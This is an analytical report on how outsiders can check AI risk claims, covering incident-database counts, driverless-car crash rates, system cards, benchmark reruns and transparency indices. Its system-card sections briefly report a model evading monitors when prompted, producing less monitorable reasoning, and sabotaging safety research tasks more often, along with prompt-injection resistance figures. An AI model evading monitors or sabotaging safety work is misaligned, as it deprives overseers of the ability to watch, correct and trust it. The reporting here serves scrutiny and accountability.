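Abraham and colleagues first applied the method to autonomous vehicles. They found 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in AIID between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of months. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. A few very late reports account for much of that average, since the curve the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days. They did not correct for publicity here, because they judged that surges of coverage after fatal crashes were too brief to distort the series.

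This topic allows a rare test of news-based data. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report every collision within ten days, whether or not a journalist takes an interest. Abraham and colleagues compared the two series from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months of overlap, although those dates span only 74.)

The AIID series tracked the official one poorly. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the AIID series by two months raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant, so late reporting does not explain the mismatch.

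The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

At one point the two records moved in opposite directions. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the official reports, Cruise's collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID series rose slightly, because the accident and the suspension attracted so much coverage. A reader who relied on AIID might have concluded that the danger was growing when Cruise had in fact suspended operations.

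AIID and the official series could not match in 54% of the months compared, because AIID had no incidents in those months and the official series never entered the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. They agreed in about one in three of the remaining months.

The two series also cover different events. The 75 AIID incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas supervised by a driver, while the official reports include trivial scrapes. The comparison therefore does not measure what share of crashes AIID records, but it does show that AIID's monthly count cannot replace a crash count, even after correction.

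For the four years with official mileage data, AIID contained 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell over that period, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than more dangerous driving. That may be right, but 39 incidents are too few to establish it.

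They propose that panels of experts interpret the data. As a demonstration, they read the AIID reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. But they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in risk come mainly from changes in miles driven. They therefore assumed an answer to the question they were meant to be using the data to investigate. The same researchers had also analysed the official reports, so the test was not blind.

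### Deepfakes, where no official count exists

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents in AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. No regulator counts deepfakes or the people who make them, so the researchers measured exposure by the number of stars (public bookmarks) given to eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight after 24 months.

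They then estimated how many incidents to expect each month, given the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a general time trend. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). After these adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so Abraham and colleagues argue that adjusting the count showed the change a year sooner.

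The March 2022 break depends on the software dividing the series into three periods. In their alternative version with five, the adjusted level is far below its long-run average from July 2020 to September 2021, then returns to about average. It rises clearly above average only in January 2023, about when the raw count surges. Both versions show a rise above average, but only the three-period version supports the early warning.

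The results of the five-period version also depend heavily on the exposure measure. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period, yet the adjusted level fell almost to average because the number of GitHub stars had grown so much. If stars are a good measure of deepfake production, each use of the tools had become less likely to lead to a recorded incident. But giving a star takes almost no effort, and someone who makes deepfakes with a commercial app may never visit GitHub. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal.

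The name given to a phase depends on the rules chosen. The six-phase scheme labels the months since March 2022 "endemic mitigated", but the simplified scheme labels them "endemic unmitigated". A policymaker would draw opposite conclusions from these labels about whether existing measures work.

### What driverless cars show with better data

Outsiders come closest to filling in all three terms of the identity for crashes of driverless cars. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until mid-2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact.

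Mengesha and colleagues used these reports for another case. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Their method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

That weight is probably too high, because the reporting rules changed between the two periods. From 16 June 2025, NHTSA no longer required reports of many minor incidents, and the calculation does not adjust for this. If companies would have reported about 1,760 crashes in 2025 under the old rules, the rate per mile did not fall. Many reports could be missing. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that 78% of the crashes they examined from 2021 to 2024 were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

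Their study shows that a fair comparison takes a lot of work, even when reports are mandatory. The federal data for July 2021 to December 2024 contained 1,692 records. They removed repeat reports of the same event, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or involved a car under manual control, as well as two with no usable description, which left 736.

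Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that time, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

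The result depends on the adjustment for reporting. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate directly with the human rate would make Waymo cars appear to crash nearly twice as often as human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes to count was subjective, but only a large number of mistakes would reverse their finding. Waymo would need about 203 countable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

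### Why Waymo's figure is higher

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas. This looks like a better result than the institute's 68%, but the two figures measure different outcomes:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to police | Crashes with any reported injury |
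| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Through March 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | More than 220 million |
| Reduction in main outcome | 68% | 82% |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 81% | 82% |

When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes that caused injury, they found a reduction of 81%, based on 14 Waymo crashes. This is close to the company's own figure for the same kind of outcome, although the two analyses cover different periods and use different methods. Waymo has since updated its results to the end of June 2026, by which time its cars had driven about 271 million miles. On its safety page, it reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

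Driverless cars injure fewer people per mile partly because they are often empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Having fewer people on the road to be hurt is a benefit unless robotaxis add to traffic, but it means that a fall in injuries per mile overstates how much better the cars avoid collisions.

The results also apply only to the places where Waymo operates. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', though this figure is based on two crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

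The outside study still depends partly on Waymo, because only the company knows how far its cars have driven. US law does not require companies to report driverless mileage nationally, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that might have merited a police report, but without comparable mileage data they could not calculate Cruise's crash rate.

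Waymo (2025) publishes downloadable files listing its mileage by location and the federal identifier of each crash. Outsiders can therefore match the crashes to federal records, but they have no similar record for checking the mileage. But 64 crashes would equal the human rate only if the true mileage were about 16 million, less than a third of what Waymo published.

The companies also supply the crash reports, which are not always complete. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2024 settlement between NHTSA and Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. Some companies also redact their crash descriptions, occasionally in full.

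Cars that are safer than human drivers are not necessarily becoming safer over time. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 police-reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but their mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million, so the rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The much larger mileage since then should allow a more precise estimate, but researchers will have to account for the change in reporting rules in June 2025. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as the number of reports grows.

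## How far can a developer's model card be checked?

Outsiders can usually tell whether a model card leaves out an important topic or contradicts another public document. They can rerun only some of its tests and must rely on the developer's reported results for the rest, much as the researchers who studied driverless cars relied on Waymo for its mileage.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way to document an AI model. Leading developers now publish longer documents, which they often call system cards because they also cover the safeguards around the model.

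### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September. It covers training, use of the model inside OpenAI, and tests of how the model handles harmful requests, teenage users, images and attempts to manipulate it. It opens with OpenAI's main conclusions, including that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

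The level of detail varies widely by topic. OpenAI says little more about the training data than that it was diverse and was filtered, partly to reduce personal information. But it gives exact figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The share of these attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so its failure rate fell about 18-fold.

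The results do not all describe the same system. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without the commercial product's filters, but it tested behaviour towards teenagers with its protections for under-18s on. It also deliberately chose difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the figures in the older cards even if both are correct.

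Some of the findings are unfavourable. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Such admissions are more credible than favourable claims because a company has little reason to invent them, but readers cannot tell what else the company found.

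### What is missing from the card?

The largest studies of missing information cover Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models. Liang and colleagues (2024) collected the site's 32,111 model cards in October 2022. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, reused that collection and added a much larger one from July 2024. They searched every card for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse, then used a language model to extract the risks.

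| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| With a section on risks | 5,546 (17%) | 64,116 (14%) |
| With real information in that section | 13% or 16% | 9,668 (2%) |
| With risk text not copied from another card | 322 (1%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |

The share of model cards with real information about risks fell much more than the share with a risk section, which went from 17% to 14%. In 2024, 52,983 of the risk sections were just the default template, where the author is meant to fill in the risks, and only about 2% of all cards had real information about them. The 2022 share with real information is uncertain because Rao and colleagues give the number of cards with risk sections as 5,546 in one place and 4,546 in another, but it was many times higher than 2% on either figure.

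Rao and colleagues then compared the risks that developers mention with 869 incidents from AIID:

| Type of risk | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
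| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

They conclude that developers overlook malicious use, especially fraud, perhaps because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict. The gap between 4% and 22% is probably too wide to be explained by labelling errors, although the language model that sorted the risks matched human labels on only 84% of a sample of 50.

The exact shares are less reliable because AIID is biased towards newsworthy harms. The developers' column also counts copied text each time it appears, so a few popular cards may account for much of it.

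Findings about model cards on Hugging Face are a poor guide to the cards of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Rao and colleagues suspect that many Hugging Face cards describe modified versions of someone else's model and reuse the original's risk section. Leading developers rarely leave that section blank, and the usual problem with their cards is that outsiders cannot check the details it gives. Cards for downloadable models are easier to verify in one respect, because anyone can test the model.

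*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes an automated audit of 50 models, including some from the leading developers, that cost less than $3 in total. For each topic on a checklist, software searched the web for documentation, and three language models voted on whether it was detailed, superficial or absent.

The 50 models lost more points on the topic of deceptive behaviour by models than on any other, 148 out of a possible 200 (four per model). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (invented facts) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

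The result of such an audit depends heavily on its checklist. Mamirov and colleagues give xAI, the developer of Grok, about 80%, one of the highest scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the same company 14 out of 100, one of the two lowest.

Both scores could be fair, because the *Atlas* gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, the focus of xAI's Grok 4.1 documents, while the index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the models. Neither score shows whether the documents are true. The *Atlas* also shows signs of haste, describing a checklist of 23 topics but listing 36.

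An audit of existing cards can also miss products that have none. Researchers can find these by listing everything a company has released and matching each product to a card and a date. For instance, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. For GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power on each question, OpenAI generally treated the standard version's safety results as strong proxies. That may be reasonable for how politely a model refuses, but it is a weaker assumption for dangerous skills, because extra computing power can make a model more capable.

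### Does the card agree with other documents?

Researchers without access to a model can still check whether its card is consistent with other documents. In 2026 researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and the less restricted Mythos to approved organisations.

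Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, meaning test questions that end up in the training data. Readers can discover this omission only by comparing the new card with earlier ones. Simula found that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google.

Simula mainly criticizes the card's emphasis. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card but, according to Simula, put it beneath a reassuring headline. The ratio alone does not show how serious the problem is, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

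The two accounts of prompt injection differ in a similar way. Simula reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks. Anthropic emphasises that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside testing company. But Anthropic also reports that the model did better than one earlier model and worse than another on safety tests for coding and computer use. Both accounts can therefore be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong impression.

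Changes in wording can be just as easy to miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anyone who saw only the new card's "low" could take it as good news without realizing that the rating had gone up.

Some reviewers now read each card mainly for such changes. Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a review of the card that focuses on what is new. One heading in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the section on alignment risk a "delta", an update to an earlier assessment, so a reader needs both to judge the update.

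Readers can also check a model card against outside evaluators' own reports. In April, a day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. Anyone with both documents could have noticed the mismatch. The same day, Anthropic removed a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview, which came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and outsiders would have had almost no chance of catching that error.

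Readers can also check a model card against the company's safety framework. OpenAI states that its framework requires safeguards for Astra even inside the company, and the card lists encryption, access controls and monitoring that can alert staff to stop a job. The two documents cannot establish whether the monitoring works or covers every job.

### How old copies reveal edits

Developers often change a card after publication. To find the changes, an outsider needs a copy of the original, either saved at the time or retrieved from a public web archive. Software can then compare the old and new text line by line. The outsider can check each difference against the card's changelog, the developer's list of revisions, to find silent edits, which are changes the developer has not listed.

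The dates of the archived copies also show roughly when an edit happened. If a sentence appears in Monday's copy but not Thursday's, the developer removed it in between. But archives save pages only now and then, so they can miss an edit that the developer soon reverses. A text comparison also misses changes to numbers inside images.

An old copy of a model card can add information even when the developer discloses an edit, as the Fable 5 card shows. At release on 9 June, Anthropic described a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people build advanced language models. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* copied the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

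Two days later, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send such requests to one of its Opus models instead, and rewrote the description. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the change, but the commenter's copy preserves the exact wording that Anthropic replaced.

Debate about the card can also become confused when people read different versions. Simula criticises Anthropic for using a safeguard that lowers performance without explicitly telling users. This criticism fits the 9 June version better than the revised one. Auditors should therefore give the date of the version they read and ideally keep a copy.

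A changelog may record a change without preserving the earlier version. In September OpenAI noted that it had removed from the Astra card a plot comparing models, "to reduce confusion", and had corrected the results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration. The entries do not give the old values. An archived copy of the original card would let outsiders judge whether the plot was confusing and how large the error was.

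### When outsiders rerun the tests

Most reported test results have no second source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests). Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

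This does not show that half of all published scores are wrong, because researchers may be more likely to retest results that look doubtful, and part of the disagreement is chance. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 93%, the standard error of one run is at most √(0.93 × 0.07 / 198), or 1.8 percentage points. Two properly conducted runs could then differ by up to about five points, using a 95% margin.

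Larger differences need another explanation, and outsiders often lack the information to find it. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as the prompt format, the maximum answer length and the "temperature" (which controls how random the replies are), and found at least one missing for 96.5% of results. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of these settings, while the third parties' contained 16.6%. Some settings may be public but absent from the database, so actual reporting could be somewhat more complete.

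Sometimes the developer has made a mistake. One example is the HealthBench misconfiguration, which OpenAI corrected 19 days after publishing the card. Anthropic made a smaller mistake in the Fable 5 card. It first wrote that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max effort", and later corrected this to "high effort". An outsider who had followed the original description would probably have got a lower score and might have suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

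In other cases both scores are correct but the testers used different rules. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's filters blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A tester using the API could count a blocked question as a failure or send it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI (2026) describes the consequences in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The testing company Vals AI published scores under both rules:

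| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The choice of rule barely changed the overall score, but it changed the GPQA Diamond score by 37.6 points. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 (37.62 / 93.18). The higher score fairly measures what a customer with the fallback switched on receives, but it is misleading as a measure of Fable 5 itself.

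The switch was easy to overlook because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log and did not show it in the answer. Anthropic then withdrew the model for a time because of US export controls, and when it returned in July, many users thought it had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside testing company found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

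A developer may also report results for a version that the public cannot use. In September Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 side by side. Although the two share weights, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. According to paddo, this was because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An outsider who tested Fable and compared its score with Mythos's would find a gap even if Anthropic had made no mistake. The same could happen with the current versions, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

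OpenAI announced that its o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released model. The gap did not show that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 and the two tests used different sets of problems.

On LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. That version earned a high ranking, but Meta released a different one for download.

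Outsiders cannot always run a test. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Simula found that several of Anthropic's strongest results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer, and that similar practices are common at other leading developers.

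### Which claims about GPT-6 Astra could an outsider rerun?

The system card and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, contain very different kinds of claims. The launch page lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning.

| Claim | Could an outsider rerun the test? |
|---|---|
| HealthBench scores | Largely, because the questions and scoring guides are public |
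| 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI could, but most of the problems are private |
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | The ARC Prize Foundation could, using its private test set |
| Resistance to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests | Gray Swan could |
| 99.79% resistance to prompt injection in OpenAI's own tests | No, because OpenAI's internal attack system generates the attacks |
| Safer replies to difficult requests | No, because the test draws on private user conversations and runs without the product's filters |
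| About half as many serious misbehaviour flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | No, because the simulation used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
| Monitoring of all external use in which Astra operates tools | No, because this is a claim about OpenAI's conduct |
| Encryption of the model inside the company | No, for the same reason |

Capability claims are easier to check than safety claims, partly for good reasons. Publishing the safety tests could help attackers, and publishing real users' conversations would violate their privacy. Outsiders could try new attacks on the product, but they would be measuring the model and its filters together, whereas OpenAI tested the model alone.

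A developer can narrow this gap without publishing the prompts by letting an outside organisation run its own tests and report the results separately. OpenAI partly did this by working with Gray Swan, but the two ran the tests together and OpenAI reports the results in its own card. If Gray Swan published a separate report with the number of attacks and the exact version of the model, readers could check OpenAI's account against it.

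## What does a company transparency score measure?

A transparency score measures how much of a researcher's checklist a company has disclosed, and not whether the disclosures are true or whether the company behaves well. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade leading AI companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products.)

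The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of this movement comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored and how they gathered the information.

### How the researchers produce a score

The 2025 edition had five steps:

1. The researchers wrote the indicators. Of the 100, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.
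2. They contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on their flagship model. The researchers added six important companies that had not agreed.
3. The seven companies answered each indicator in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched the companies' websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings.
4. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.
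5. Each company received its draft scores and could contest them, clarify its answers or disclose more.

Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The 138 disagreements average about 11 per company, so a two-point gap, such as the one between Google and Amazon, means little.

One indicator in 2025 gave a company a point for listing the capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Seven of the 13 companies earned it. In 2024, any clear description of several capabilities was enough, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues tightened the rule because an answer as broad as "text generation" isn't useful to readers.

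| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
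| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers |

The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know how a supplier made a model before they build on it. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, but only IBM names the sources of its licensed training data. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports.

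### Did companies become more open in 2024?

Developers disclosed more for the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index than for the 2023 edition, mainly because the researchers asked them to. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information about ten developers. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which could include facts that had never been public.

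*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 14 participating developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This raised the average score by only 14.2 points because some of the new answers were not detailed enough to earn a point. Without the new information, the average would have been about 44, or 7 points higher than in 2023. That increase could come from documents published between the two editions, the different set of developers, or public material that the 2023 search had missed.

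The change in which developers took part explains little of the rise, because the eight developers scored in both years gained 19 points on average. The researchers scored three of them on the same model both times. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 for Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 for GPT-4. AI21 Labs did not release a new flagship model, but it published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and figures such as the carbon emissions from training.

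The public learned more as a result, but companies earned some points by showing that they had nothing to describe. The share of points earned for disclosing how companies treat the workers who prepare training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers use no outside workers for this. Among the other 11, the share was 36%.

### Did companies become less open in 2025?

Some did, but the 17-point fall in the average greatly overstates the change. The university's own announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presents the result as a trend across the industry. Yet the companies, the authorship of the reports and the indicators all changed at once. The scores allow a rough correction for the first two:

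| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 points of the 17-point drop therefore come from the change in which companies were scored. The five developers that appeared only in 2024 averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

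The change in the last row is small because large gains and losses mostly offset each other. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five companies lost an average of 12.

The published scores don't allow a similar correction for changes in the indicators. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, a company must now publish its code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible test.

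Other criteria became easier to meet. Several now cover only the five largest sources of data, and a company can earn some points by saying that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. The researchers could measure the net effect of the changes by scoring a sample of the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules.

The best evidence of a change in company behaviour comes from facts that companies used to disclose about their flagship models and no longer do. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

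- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) but not in 2025. It also stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2024. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.
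- Meta had also listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report.

These examples show that some companies withdrew information, but they are not a full count. Each withdrawn fact lowers a company's score by roughly a point, so the few listed for Meta cannot account for most of the 29 points it lost. The rest could come from other withdrawals or the new indicators.

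Mistral's 37-point drop is even harder to interpret. In 2024 the company submitted a report on Mistral 7B, a model anyone could download. In 2025 it submitted no report, and the researchers scored Mistral Medium 3, which is available only as a service. The drop may reflect the choice of model and the missing report as much as a change in what Mistral is willing to disclose.

### How effort raises the score

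Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. One reason is that a company can publish facts in its report that no search would find, such as how it organises its staff. Only company-written reports earned points on 59% of the indicators covering training data, computing power and other inputs.

Secretive companies may also be less willing to take part. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a list of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, a ratio of about 1.3, compared with 2.2 for overall scores. This suggests that non-participants were somewhat less open to begin with, and that writing a report also raised a company's score. Six indicators are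 too few to show how much each explanation matters.

Companies can also raise their scores by contesting the drafts. They clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points between the first draft and the final version, nearly a quarter of the final average. Anthropic did not write a report, but it engaged extensively at this stage and finished fourth.

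Almost every one of IBM's answers copies the format of the example the researchers supplied. This is legitimate, because the public still gets the information. But two companies with equally open policies can get quite different scores if only one has staff to spare for the index. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

A company can also influence its score by choosing which model to put forward. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might nominate its most transparent model as its flagship, and that they cannot see enough of the developer's operations to check.

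### Why silence can count as zero

The index measures what the public can find out, so a company's silence is unambiguous, unlike a gap in an incident database. If a company pays its data workers well but never says so, the public cannot know it, and zero is the correct score, although it does not show what the workers actually earn.

A zero can still be wrong if the researchers overlook a public document. An AI search agent they tried found further material on an average of 13 indicators per company, which they added to the reports. The rules also require an explicit statement, so a company that trained on its own computers but thought this too obvious to mention gets no point for disclosing the owner.

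### Why a high score does not mean a safe company

A company earns a point by making a sufficiently specific statement, but the scorers do not audit the facts behind it. IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million. Both earned the point, although outsiders cannot see the accounts that would confirm these numbers.

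Nor does the content of a disclosure affect the score. For the indicator on risk tests, IBM published results for seven kinds of harm, ranging from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. It would have earned the same point for publishing much worse results. (IBM labelled these figures Granite 3.0, while the model the researchers list for IBM is Granite 3.3.)

Every indicator also has the same weight. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies do, counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests when the model comes out, which only four do. The individual indicators are therefore more useful than the total score to a reader who cares mainly about safety.

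Companies have an incentive to present disclosure as evidence of quality. After the 2024 edition, AI21 told potential customers that its high score "underscores the reliability of our generative AI models", although the index had not tested reliability.

Rankings depend on what the checklist covers, as xAI's high score in the *AI Transparency Atlas* showed. *Silent Updates* (2026) graded nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models already in use. OpenAI came first, with 62% of the available points, and Meta came last. In the 2025 index, OpenAI ranked seventh of 13.

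Average scores are not comparable across checklists either. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. The average score was 64%, and the lowest was 43%. Many of the highest-scoring models have downloadable weights, and several of the highest-scoring models come from Google, Meta and OpenAI. All three companies scored below 45 in the 2025 index, which assessed them on different models.

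### The case for scoring companies anyway

Bommasani and colleagues concede that companies can game an index and can use transparency to deflect scrutiny of their conduct. They argue that an index is still useful because it gives companies concrete targets and helps employees who want their employer to disclose more. Some developers told the researchers they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were.

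They also cite evidence from other fields. The Human Development Index's method changed several times in response to academic criticism, and they still consider it one of the most trusted measures of its kind. A 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on privacy and free expression, concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups.

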